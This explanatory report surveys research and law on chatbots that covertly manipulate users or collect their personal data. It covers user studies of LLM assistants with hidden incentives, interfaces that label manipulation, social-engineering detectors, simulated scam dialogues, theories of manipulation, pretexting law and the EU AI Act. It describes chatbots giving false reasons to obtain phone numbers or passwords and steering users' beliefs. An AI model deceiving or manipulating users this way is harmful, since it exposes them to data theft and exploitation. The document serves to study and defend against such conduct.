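People are only slightly better than chance at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people, without training or equipment, judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, each judge saw or heard 16 messages of less than a minute, half of them lies. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

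Practice doesn't seem to make people better at detecting lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo, in which experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. The best individual scores, about 75%, were no higher than the luckiest guessers would have reached.

Lies are hard to detect partly because liars don't behave very differently from anyone else. In *Cues to deception* (2003), DePaulo and colleagues collected 1,338 estimates of how 158 possible cues relate to lying. Liars were somewhat tenser and less forthcoming, and their stories were less compelling and had fewer ordinary imperfections. But many of the behaviours had little or no discernible link to lying. Later reviewers called the link between nonverbal behaviour and deception faint and unreliable, although some specialists in the field dispute this.

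Hartwig and Bond concluded in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) that people miss lies more because the cues are weak than because they look for the wrong ones. If so, teaching people better cues would not help much, because there are few good ones. Nervousness can even mislead. Bond and DePaulo found that people who badly want to be believed look deceptive, and suspect that this happens to honest people too.

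The lack of visible nervousness in a chatbot therefore makes its deception only slightly harder to detect. In these experiments, everything the judges could see and hear improved their accuracy by about four percentage points. The experiments may understate how well people detect lies in ordinary life, where they can ask questions, take their time and check facts. They may also overstate it, because the judges knew that some of the speakers were lying, while someone asking a chatbot about her rent has no such warning.

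Much of what a covert collector writes also can't be identified as a lie, because questions such as "How old are your children?" are neither true nor false. A user has to work out what the question is for, and these experiments did not test whether users can do that.

### Which cues remain when a model asks

A person who wonders whether someone is deceiving them can consider the asker's state of mind, the story or the request itself.

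| Cue | With a human asker | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind, such as a nervous voice or hesitation | Sometimes present, but a poor guide | Absent |
| Story, such as contradictions or an identity nobody can confirm | Useful to someone who checks | Still present, and easier to reread |
| Request, such as irrelevant, excessive or badly timed questions | Useful to someone who knows what is normal | Still present, but a useful service can make the questions seem normal |

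Users can't look for signs of nerves in a language model, and its style is a poor guide to whether its operator is honest. DePaulo and colleagues found that liars' stories had fewer ordinary imperfections than truthful ones, but a model writes smoothly in either case. In the week-long WhatsApp experiment, one volunteer became suspicious because the partner's answers were so kind. That was a good reason to suspect a machine, but it wasn't evidence of manipulation, because an honest assistant would have been just as kind.

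A chatbot's false story can contradict itself just as a human's can, and a transcript makes the contradictions easier to find, but people may not act on them. When the model in the WhatsApp experiment forgot a name or introduced itself twice, volunteers accepted its excuses. A chatbot that admits to being software also needs less of a story, so users are left to check who runs it and whether it can do what it claims. The student in the Tsinghua trial who gave a phone number for study reminders could have discovered the deception when no reminder came, but by then the operator would have had the number.

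The request is the most useful of the three because it doesn't depend on who or what is asking. Participants in the 502-person trial easily noticed questions unrelated to their problem, but they were less critical when the chatbot was friendly.

A user can judge a request, though, only if she knows what the service needs. With a chatbot, she can sometimes test this. If she asks for the same rent estimate again without giving her phone number or date of birth and the answer stays the same, the chatbot did not need them for the estimate. A caller posing as a benefits clerk would be unlikely to tolerate such a test. But the test exposes only details that don't affect the answer. Because the estimate depends on her income, she could not tell from the conversation that the operator also wanted that figure for another purpose.

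### Reading for a hidden incentive

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied 1,035 people in the US and UK who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Some got a neutral assistant, and others got one with a hidden incentive that was either harmful, such as making the user more dependent on AI, or meant to benefit the user. In half of the conditions, the assistant also had a profile of the user. Participants rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100, both before and after five to ten exchanges with the assistant.

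One kind of harmful incentive was to weaken people's concern for their privacy. For example, a user might ask whether companies can be trusted with personal data, and the researchers would measure whether she came to agree that companies generally act in users' best interests. This measures a belief related to data collection rather than whether users disclose data. The consent form told participants not to enter names, addresses or phone numbers, so the study can't show whether the assistant could have obtained any.

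People whose assistant had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. Ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, but this figure ignores the direction of the change and includes people who talked to the neutral assistant, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. The survey asked people how manipulative they thought their assistant had been, but the paper doesn't report their answers, which would have been the most direct evidence of whether users noticed the manipulation.

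Two trained annotators rated a small sample of the conversations, 17 of which were used to measure how well they agreed. On a five-point scale for how strongly the assistant pursued a hidden incentive, the manipulative versions averaged 4.5 and the neutral ones 1.4. The manipulation was therefore visible in the text, at least to readers looking for it. Identifying the tactic seems harder than noticing that a chatbot is steering the conversation. The annotators were much less consistent about tactics, choosing the same label for only 55% of the replies they both read.

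Software did worse. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o apply earlier researchers' instructions for detecting manipulation to every conversation. Of the nine resulting scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was related to how much people's beliefs changed, and that correlation was weak (0.14). The researchers point out that the other detectors may still spot manipulative language, as intended. A conversation can contain plenty of such language without changing people's beliefs.

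Data collection is easier to detect in a transcript than a change of belief, which has to be inferred. The transcript shows whether a user gave a phone number, but it is harder to tell whether the chatbot had a good reason to ask for it.

### Labelling manipulation during the conversation

A warning might work better if it appeared during the conversation. The leaflets at the Dutch university warned about telephone scams days or weeks in advance, and their effect seemed to fade. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that labels manipulation as it happens.

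The study's 488 participants, all in the US, asked for advice from a Gemini model with a harmful hidden objective. After the model's third reply, about half of them saw a notice saying that the chatbot could be manipulative and naming the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply. Participants could click to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the incentive it might serve, and could open a summary of the whole conversation.

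People who had the interface moved an average of 3.3 points towards the belief that the model was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for those without it, a reduction of 78%. The difference is 0.5 standard deviations, larger than the effect of most techniques that human askers have used in experiments. Those who saw the labels also had less trust in the chatbot's good intentions, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.0.

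Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they tested all the parts of the interface together, so the experiment can't show how much of this protection came from the labels. A single notice that the chatbot might be manipulative could have had much the same effect.

More importantly, the experiment did not measure false alarms. Every participant talked to a manipulative model, so any increase in suspicion counted as an improvement. People might have rejected good advice just as readily if the same notice had appeared beside an honest assistant. To find out, the researchers would have needed a third group that used an honest assistant with the notice.

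False alarms would probably be common in practice, because the labels relied on information that users of a real chatbot would not have. Before each reply, the model wrote down which tactic it was about to use, and the interface displayed that plan, which a dishonest operator would be unlikely to provide. Smith and colleagues also tried to label replies from the text alone. Two of them labeled 100 replies by hand and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49), and a language model's labels barely matched theirs (0.01 to 0.11).

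The labels had other drawbacks. In a pilot study with 12 people, a permanent panel listing every tactic overwhelmed users, and the researchers removed it. Trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups by the end of the main experiment, after the researchers had revealed the deception. The belief that such assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among people who had seen the labels. That loss of trust is reasonable after talking to a manipulative chatbot, but it could also put people off honest ones. Smith and colleagues also worry that users might feel protected by the warnings and stay in a conversation they ought to leave. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have left.

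Even people who saw the labels challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their messages. They more often argued with what it said or asked for something more specific, and in 40.5% of their messages they carried on without resistance. A user who treats a request for her birthday the same way might ask how the chatbot will use it and get a plausible answer.

Timing would be a more serious problem for personal data than it was for beliefs. A user who learns after the third reply that a chatbot is manipulative can still change her mind about its advice, but she can't take back a date of birth she has already shared. To protect her data, a warning would have to come before she sent the message.

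### Privacy notices before a message goes out

Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, tested a notice that opened in a panel beside the chat when the user tried to send a message containing personal details. The panel listed each detail, and the user could remove it, replace it with a fake, make it less specific or send it unchanged. The software ran in the user's browser, so it could check a message before any of it reached the chatbot.

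Ten computer science students used an imitation of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching contracts. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about privacy. In the first session, without the panel that flags personal details, eight students made no attempt to protect those in the documents, and another made only a few. In the second session, with the panel, nine tried to send details that it flagged. Three of them disguised all the flagged details, five disguised some and one sent them all unchanged. After seeing the panel, four students also began removing some details themselves before sending.

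The result is encouraging, but the study was small and the panel always came second, so some of the change may have come from practice. The documents were also fictional, and students might have taken more care with their own records.

The researchers deliberately designed the panel to detect names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers, but not health or financial details. Only one student looked for details it had missed. Four others noticed some, such as a bank account number, or said there might be more, but did nothing about them. One student stopped using the panel to disguise details after switching off ChatGPT's memory and its use of conversations for training, trusting the company to honour those settings. The settings would not protect users from an operator who receives the conversation through its own software.

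This kind of privacy notice also raises what amounts to a false alarm whenever it flags a detail the chatbot needs. Students complained that fake names would appear in the results and have to be corrected by hand, and that identical replacements made it impossible to tell people in a document apart. Several left details in because they feared that removing them would make the answers less accurate.

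The students' reasons for sharing are more worrying than the blind spot. Eight of the ten decided partly on whether a detail seemed relevant to the task, which is sensible with an honest assistant but is also the judgement that a pretext distorts. They were pasting in documents, and nobody was trying to persuade them that a detail mattered. If a chatbot had said it needed a date of birth to work out an entitlement, the panel would still have flagged the date, but the user would have had a reason to ignore the flag.

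Letting users substitute fake details for real ones could still help against a covert collector. In the 502-person trial, many people invented details for the chatbots that annoyed them, but few did so for the friendly one. A panel can offer a false phone number whenever a real one appears, whether or not the user is annoyed.

### Software that looks for social engineering

Content filters missed the romance-baiting dialogues because no single message looked abusive or criminal. Other researchers have built classifiers that analyze a whole conversation to detect whether one side is using social engineering.

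Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, had language models write conversations to test such software on. One model played a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency on a professional network. Another played the person being contacted, with a personality based on a standard psychological scale. In 900 conversations, the first model had instructions to obtain personal data, financial details or intellectual property. In 450 others, it played the same role without that aim.

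The researchers then tested how well several detectors could identify malicious conversations. Their own detector, SE-OmniGuard, uses small models to examine the target's personality, the attacker's strategy and any information exchanged, then passes the results to a larger model, which decides whether the conversation is malicious. The paper reports accuracy and F1, a score that combines the share of malicious conversations caught with the share of flagged conversations that were malicious. The last two columns below are calculated from those scores, which are consistent with a test set of 300 malicious and 300 benign conversations.

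| Detector | Accuracy | Malicious conversations caught | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 58% | 16% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, two examples | 67% | 38% | 4% |
| Llama 3, two examples | 58% | 89% | 73% |
| SE-OmniGuard | 81% | 82% | 19% |

GPT-4o hardly ever raised a false alarm but missed most of the attacks. (The paper's text suggests the model was actually the smaller GPT-4o-mini.) Llama 3 caught nearly all of them by flagging almost everything. SE-OmniGuard did much better than either, but its 19% false-alarm rate would make it hard to use. If one conversation in a hundred were malicious, it would raise about 23 false alarms for every attack it caught, and users would soon learn to ignore it.

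SE-OmniGuard also had an unfair advantage because the researchers told it the target's personality, which they had written themselves. They describe the system as a proof of concept and say that a practical version would have to infer personality from other evidence. That version would therefore have to profile the users whose privacy it is meant to protect.

Attackers who gained neither trust nor information were the easiest to detect because they repeated their requests and made them more openly. Those who had won the target's trust but not yet obtained any information were harder to detect. Users in the 502-person trial likewise objected more to the direct chatbot than to the reciprocal one. If both people and software mainly notice pushy requests, a classifier may not catch much that users would miss.

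### What a simulated victim cannot show

The largest collection of simulated attacks comes from *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had eight language models play scammer and victim against one another in English and Chinese, using ten types of fraud that China's Ministry of Public Security described. This produced 18,648 dialogues of up to ten turns. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT models, which refused from the first turn to play the scammer.

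The scams succeeded in 4% to 5% of the dialogues. The victim recognised the scam in about a third or slightly more. Others reached the turn limit with no result, and the rest broke down, mostly because a model's safety rules stopped it from continuing. Victims commonly questioned the scammer's credentials, refused to move to another channel, stalled or asked for independent confirmation.

This is good advice, but it is weak evidence of how people behave. The instructions described the victim as an ordinary user in a potentially suspicious situation, a warning that real targets don't get. The model had no savings to lose, no problem it needed help with, and only placeholder verification codes to give away. Its training on a great deal of text about fraud also helped it produce the answers a careful person ought to give.

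In that respect a simulated victim resembles the Dutch academics. Almost none of them expected to give a stranger their office key, but most untrained employees handed theirs over. Yuan and colleagues say that their success rates do not estimate how well real scams work.

Kumarage and colleagues go further and claim that their simulated victims reproduce known human weaknesses. Highly agreeable victims gave away more information, as earlier research on people would suggest. So did highly conscientious victims, which the researchers attribute to their tendency to follow rules and defer to authority. But the paper also cites research linking *low* conscientiousness to careless behaviour online. Because either result would have matched some earlier finding, the match is weak evidence that the simulation is realistic. A model told to act agreeable may also just be reproducing how its training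 text describes agreeable people.

Simulations remain useful for comparing detectors, because researchers know which side had a hidden aim, and for studying attacks without deceiving anyone. But a detector that does well on them has learned to recognise how one model imitates a scammer and another imitates a victim. Detectors also have to cope with human users, who make typing errors, change the subject, lose interest and lie about their age.

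### Inspecting the transcript, the system prompt and the data flow

Each of these methods relies on the conversation. Someone with more access could also read the operator's instructions or track the data after it leaves the chat.

| What to inspect | Who can do it | What it can reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The user, and whoever stores the conversation | Which details the chatbot asked for and the reasons it gave | Why the operator wanted them and where they went |
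| System prompt | The operator, the provider if the prompt passes through its servers, and sometimes outside researchers | Instructions to collect data, build trust or give a false reason | What the chatbot actually said, and what the operator does with the answers |
| Data flow | The provider for data leaving its platform, researchers for some published connections, and the operator for everything after that | Which details leave the chat and which service receives them | How the chatbot got the user to provide them |

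Users can inspect only the transcript, where a skilful collector would leave the least evidence. For example, a sympathetic remark followed by a question about family could come from an honest or a dishonest adviser. Comparing many transcripts would help, because a question that seems natural in one conversation looks strange if the chatbot asks it in all of them, whatever the subject. No single user can see that pattern, but a provider could look for it across the conversations on its platform.

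The system prompt is better evidence because the operator's purpose may be written in it. An instruction to hide the reason for a question has few innocent explanations. But an operator who runs an openly available model on its own computers doesn't have to disclose the prompt, and some prompts would look innocent, such as an instruction for a companion app to remember users' birthdays. Prompts also don't always predict behaviour. In the 502-person trial, Mistral stopped asking for data after a few turns.

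Software can track where a chatbot sends data without having to interpret friendly language. The recipe GPT that passed a user's blood sugar problem to an advertising service was detectable only from its connections. But when an operator hosts a chatbot on its own website, every message goes to the operator anyway. An outsider would see the same traffic whether or not the service was honest, and couldn't see what the operator's computers did with the messages afterward.

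The methods work best together. The résumé GPT's request for a password would have looked routine both in the chat and in a list of the data the GPT collected. It stood out only because researchers also noticed that the server generated its own password.

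## Whose intent counts: theories of manipulation, law and providers' rules

The people who deploy a chatbot have intentions, and these can differ a great deal even when the conversations look alike. So even if manipulation requires an intention, and the language model itself gains nothing from knowing someone's date of birth, users may have as much to fear from a chatbot as from a caller who wants their bank details.

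Suppose three operators each run a version of the benefits chatbot, and each ends up with more of the woman's personal data than her rent estimate requires.

- Planned collection: the operator wants her details for a purpose it hides, and writes the system prompt to get them.
- Engagement: the operator wants her to keep coming back, so it tells the chatbot to be warm and curious about her life. Her personal data pile up as a by-product.
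- Accident: the operator wants only a good adviser, but the model asks unnecessary questions or makes up a reason for asking.

The task-management GPT that asked for a password and gave a false technical reason may have been an accident of this kind, since its operator may never have told it to give that reason.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), a well-known account of online manipulation, defines manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are usually open. Lying is one way to manipulate, but playing on someone's emotions or cognitive biases also counts if they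 don't notice.

Planned collection fits this definition when the chatbot hides its purpose and exploits the woman's worry about her rent. The model's lack of intention doesn't matter, because the operator has an intention and uses the model to carry it out. The direct chatbot in the 502-person trial fits less well, because its users could see that it was trying to collect personal information.

In the engagement case, the operator intends to influence how long the woman talks, not what she reveals. It may be manipulating her into staying, but it is harder to say it is manipulating her into disclosing. On this account, the accident isn't manipulation, even if she reveals the same details.

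In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk rejects the idea that manipulation has to be hidden. In one of his examples, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim notices. That would make victims partly responsible for preventing manipulation, and would encourage governments to teach people to spot it instead of restraining manipulators.

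Susser and colleagues had anticipated cases like the guilt trip, and they suspect that the manipulator in such cases has tried to hide the strategy and failed. They consider the attempt to hide central to manipulation, but think the manipulator succeeds only if the target remains unaware. This answers part of the objection, because an operator who hides its purpose is trying to manipulate every user of the chatbot, including those who see through it. It doesn't address the case of the father, who may not be hiding anything.

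Scholars also disagree about the harm. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation threatens people's autonomy, their capacity to make decisions that are their own. A reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers need evidence to show that manipulative technology reduces autonomy. The chatbot trials don't provide that evidence, because they measured what people disclosed and how they felt about the chatbot, but not whether they would stand by their decision to disclose it.

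### Manipulation as carelessness

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if he wants another person to do, think or feel something and chooses his method without caring whether it shows her any reasons she has to do so. He need not hide anything or want to harm her.

The benefits chatbot might tell the woman that it needs to know her income because her entitlement depends on it. This is true and gives her a real reason to answer. On this account, the operator is still being manipulative if it would have used the same explanation even if it were false, because it gets people to answer. A pretext in Hadnagy's broad sense can therefore be both true and manipulative.

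This account handles the engagement case better than the hidden-influence account does. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), Klenk discusses software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically keeps the one that sells the most. The site's owner may end up with a manipulative design without having chosen or even seen it. An operator could test system prompts in the same way, keeping whichever one held users' attention longest. If the winning prompt led the chatbot to ask lonely people about their families every evening, the operator could truthfully say that it had never planned to collect this information.

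Klenk extends the idea to systems with no intentions by asking what a feature is for. For him, a button that suggests the next video is manipulative if it exists to keep people watching rather than to show them why the video is worth their time. He excludes purely accidental influence, so a stray question from the benefits chatbot would not count. A habit of asking personal questions might count if the model acquired it in training because people rated attentive replies more highly.

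One objection is that this makes too many things manipulative, including most advertising and a good deal of parenting. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. He also acknowledges a risk that all generative AI would count as manipulative, which would make the label useless for telling good uses from bad. His reply works better in philosophy than in regulation, because anyone who wants to forbid manipulative chatbots would need a second test to decide which kinds of manipulation to forbid.

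*Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) approaches the same problem from the user's side. It borrows the media scholar Simone Natale's term "banal deception" for subtle influence that has become a normal part of using a product and that involves some participation by the user. A chatbot that sounds concerned would be an example. The woman knows that software isn't worried about her rent, but she may answer as if it were because the conversation goes more smoothly that way, and this can affect what she says even if nobody planned it.

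### Incentives and effects

Computer scientists have tried to define manipulation without depending on a human manipulator. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists four possible elements of a definition: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. It has intent if its behaviour can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning towards an objective. This definition of intent doesn't require the system to be conscious, and Carroll and colleagues stress that it doesn't relieve designers of responsibility.

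A chatbot trained to prolong conversations has an incentive to draw people out, but when an operator plans the data collection, the incentive is the operator's. The model may never have been rewarded for obtaining a phone number, but if it works out which question to ask next to get one, it has something like intent in this limited sense. The Tsinghua trial's adaptive chatbot is a plausible example, because it chose its strategy by judging how willing the user seemed.

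Carroll and colleagues see problems with both including intent in a definition of manipulation and leaving it out. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent in a model, but a definition without it would cover a system that did something manipulative once while trying out behaviour at random.

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2024) defines manipulation without reference to intent. He counts a statement as manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has seen all the available relevant information and had enough time to think. The definition doesn't depend on a model's inner workings or on whether it hides anything. Tarsney argues that society should hold AI to a stricter standard than people, partly because a model can talk to millions of people at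 once.

For the woman asking about rent, the test is whether she would still approve of sharing her phone number if she knew what the operator would do with it. The answer could be the same in all three cases. A chatbot that slyly asked for something she was happy to share, such as her hobbies, could also pass the test.

In his definition, Tarsney counts information as available if humanity as a whole can get at it, for example on the public internet. A secret system prompt isn't available in that sense, so on a literal reading, his well-informed user still wouldn't know why the chatbot wanted her number. His suggestion that AI-generated content should come with a record of the prompt behind it would help. If operators had to publish their system prompts, the purpose would often become available information.

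Tarsney criticises an earlier definition by Carroll and others, under which a system manipulates if it acts "as if" it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. He points out that a system's behaviour might serve no coherent goal and still push people consistently in one direction. This fits the accident case, in which a model might ask too many personal questions for no identifiable reason.

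The opposing worry is that definitions based on effects group clumsy systems with calculating ones. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, makes this objection about deception, which is narrower than manipulation. He proposes that a system deceives strategically only if its behaviour is produced by states that work like a belief that something is false and a desire for someone else to believe it. When a chatbot in the Tsinghua trial told a student that the reminders were ready, it would have deceived strategically only if it represented somewhere that there were no reminders. That distinction could help researchers who look for deception inside models, but it would make no difference to the student, who had already given the number.

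| Account | Planned collection | Engagement | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Manipulation, if the user doesn't notice | Perhaps manipulated into staying, less clearly into disclosing | Not manipulation |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | Manipulation, if the operator uses whatever works | Manipulation, if the operator keeps whatever holds attention | Only if the questions serve some function of the system |
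| Incentives and intent (Carroll and colleagues) | The operator has both; the model may plan | The model has an incentive if training rewarded long conversations | Neither, unless training rewarded such questions |
| Effect on choices (Tarsney) | Depends on whether the user would endorse sharing | Same test | Same test |

All four accounts can count planned collection as manipulation, so claiming that a model lacks intent does not excuse an operator who planned the collection. The accounts disagree mainly about the other two cases. Tarsney's comes closest to what users care about, but it is hard to apply. He estimates that properly evaluating even one model would take thousands of hours. Researchers could get a rough answer with less work by showing participants the system prompt after the conversation and asking whether they wanted their data back.

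### The Hewlett-Packard case

In 2005 and 2006, Hewlett-Packard was trying to find out who was leaking boardroom information to journalists. It hired security consultants, who used private investigators. The investigators impersonated board members and nine journalists to obtain phone records, which led to a dispute over who was responsible for the pretext.

Larry Sonsini, outside lawyer to Hewlett-Packard's board, had described the pretexting in an email as "well done and within legal limits", according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing record, *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006). Patricia Dunn, the board's former chair, testified that until that summer she hadn't realised pretexting could involve posing as someone else. Gordon (2006), in *Fingers point elsewhere in hearing on HP scandal*, reported that Dunn and her successor, Mark Hurd, agreed that the company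 had behaved horribly, but neither would take the blame.

The subcommittee's chairman, Ed Whitfield, rejected this, telling the hearing that a company is responsible for knowing what people acting on its behalf are doing and how they are doing it. He also pointed out that senior managers had directed the investigation for over a year, so this was not a case of a contractor acting on its own.

An operator that tells a chatbot to get phone numbers without saying how is in a similar position. If the chatbot invents a reminder service to get them, the operator can say that it never asked for a lie, but on Whitfield's principle that wouldn't be much of an excuse. In one respect the operator has less excuse than Hewlett-Packard, because it can usually test the chatbot before deploying it and read the transcripts afterwards.

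The courts were more lenient towards those at the top. California charged Dunn, three investigators and the company's former ethics chief with felonies, but a judge dismissed the charges against Dunn in 2007. One of the investigators pleaded guilty to federal charges and eventually received three months in prison. When a chatbot does the pretexting, there is no human investigator to charge, so if the law can't hold the operator liable, it may not hold anyone liable.

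### False statements to customers

At the time of the scandal, federal law specifically prohibited pretexting for financial records but not for phone records. Congress closed this gap with the Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act, which became *Public Law 109–476* (2007) on January 12, 2007. The Act allows sentences of up to ten years in prison.

The investigators had lied to phone companies about other people's accounts, whereas a chatbot that lied would be lying to the person whose information it was collecting. Under *18 U.S.C. § 1039* (2023), it is a crime to knowingly and intentionally obtain confidential phone records by making false statements to either a phone company's employee or its customer. The act covers only a phone company's confidential records, so it might apply to a chatbot that tricked someone into handing over her call history, but it would not apply to one that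 tricked her into giving her birthday.

The older ban on financial pretexting, in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, has the same structure. It prohibits obtaining a financial institution's customer information by making a false statement to the institution's staff or customers. A chatbot that lied to a user to get her bank account number could therefore break this law without contacting the bank. In 2003 the FTC relied partly on this act in a case against a teenager who posed as the internet company AOL in emails asking people for credit card details.

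This act, too, protects only certain information, in this case what a financial institution holds because of its relationship with the customer. An account number qualifies, but health problems or family circumstances usually don't. Neither act would cover most of what people disclosed in the 502-person trial, such as age, hobbies and country.

Criminal liability under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act also requires acting "knowingly and intentionally". An operator who wrote a false reason into the system prompt would have trouble denying that it acted this way. If the model made up the reason, prosecutors would have to show what the operator knew, and transcripts the operator had read and ignored could matter more than the prompt.

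The FTC Act, a more general American law, fills some of the gaps. It forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. The Act could cover a false reason for wanting any kind of personal data, if the reason mattered to the user's decision. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who warns that courts treat intent as important evidence in such cases even where the law doesn't require it. She also points out that when software gives every customer a different message, a company may be unable to monitor or recover all the messages.

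### Data that the user volunteers

Section 170 of Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 might seem to cover pretexting by chatbot. The section makes it a crime to obtain personal data knowingly or recklessly "without the consent of the controller", meaning the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data, such as a bank or a council.

This fits someone who phones a benefits office, poses as a colleague and gets a clerk to read out another person's file, because the office is the controller and hasn't agreed. It doesn't fit a woman who tells a chatbot about her own income, because she isn't normally the controller, in the legal sense, of facts about herself. Once the operator has her answers, the operator is likely to be the controller.

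The offence might apply if she typed in somebody else's data. Suppose she worked for a landlord and pasted in tenants' records after the chatbot gave a false reason for needing them. The landlord would be the controller and wouldn't have consented, so this section would protect the tenants' data, though it wouldn't protect her own from the same trick. If an operator deceived her to take money, prosecutors could use the Fraud Act 2006, which covers false statements intended to cause a loss or make a gain in money or property.

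General data protection law fits much better, because it doesn't depend on whether the user gave the information willingly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to handle personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. Britain has kept its own version. An operator that collects data from someone must tell that person who it is, why it wants the data and who will receive it. It may collect only what it needs for purposes it has specified.

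An operator who hides the purpose of a question breaks these rules even if the chatbot never says anything false, but making the chatbot friendly doesn't break them by itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in its guidance on fairness that organisations shouldn't use data in ways that people would find unexpected or misleading. A sympathetic chatbot that accurately explained why the operator wanted a phone number would be unlikely to breach this guidance.

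The GDPR also handles the engagement case and the accident better than the pretexting laws do. If the benefits chatbot asks for details it doesn't need, and the operator keeps them, the operator may be breaking the rule on necessity whatever it intended. But in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, that regulators can impose fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. Negligence could include deploying a chatbot without checking what it asks people.

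However, a privacy notice can formally satisfy some of these duties. A user asking about her rent is unlikely to open it, and she would learn little about why the chatbot asked for her birthday from a vague sentence about improving the service.

### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. For the ban to apply, the technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

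The words "or the effect" mean that regulators need not prove that the operator intended to distort anyone's behaviour, which brings the ban closer to Tarsney's account than to the hidden-influence account. But "purposefully" seems to make intent relevant again. When the act was still a draft, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) suggested using incentives, intent and covertness to decide which techniques were purposefully manipulative. Intent, in Carroll and colleagues' sense, would separate these techniques from incidental manipulation by a system.

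*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that a court could find the missing intention in the designers, the purpose of the product or the user. The court could also ask what effects were foreseeable, as in negligence. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also take a broad view, stating that a system may have learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it.

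Planned collection could meet most of these conditions. Engagement could too, if the operator kept its chatbot running despite having evidence that it was impairing people's judgement. The accident would be difficult to bring under the ban unless the model behaved that way regularly.

Proving significant harm is the harder obstacle. An operator who gets someone's age and hobbies, even by deception, has probably not caused it. It would be different if the operator got bank details that led to theft or secrets that led to blackmail. Since the harm may come months later and through someone else, a regulator might have to argue that it was likely from the start.

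It also matters what the user would otherwise have done. In the 502-person trial, people gave more data to the chatbot that asked openly than to the friendly one, so it would be hard to argue from that trial that rapport made them disclose. A regulator would have a better case against a false reason for asking. The student who gave a phone number to receive reminders would presumably have kept it private without the offer of reminders.

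The AI Act also requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This would help people like the volunteers in the WhatsApp experiment, who thought their partner was human. It would not help someone who knows she is talking to software but doesn't know what its operator wants.

### What providers tell operators

Model providers can forbid more than the law does, because operators have to accept their terms. OpenAI's usage policies, as of October 2025, prohibit using its services to manipulate or deceive people, exploit their vulnerabilities, or profile them without authorisation. Its rules for custom GPTs have specifically banned collecting passwords and payment card details, although many GPTs in its store broke at least one of its rules.

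Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids collecting or soliciting private information without permission, and gives health data and non-public contact details as examples. A user's answer is weak evidence of permission if she answered because she was given a false reason for the question.

The companies also publish documents about how they want their models to behave, and these documents matter more during a conversation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets operators restrict what Claude does and give it a persona, but not turn it against users. Whatever the operator says, Claude should not deceive users in ways that damage their interests or psychologically manipulate them against those interests. It should also refuse to help with illegal action against them, including unauthorised data collection.

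OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The February 2025 version ranked developers' instructions above users' and let developers explicitly override the default of honesty towards the user, within the limits of OpenAI's other rules. This gave developers more room to use a false persona or story, but not to use one for fraud, which OpenAI's policies ban separately.

None of these rules binds an operator who runs an openly available model on its own computers, as the researchers in the 502-person trial did. Licences for such models often forbid harmful uses, but the company that made the model can't see the transcripts or cut off the operator's access.

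### Whether models follow the rules

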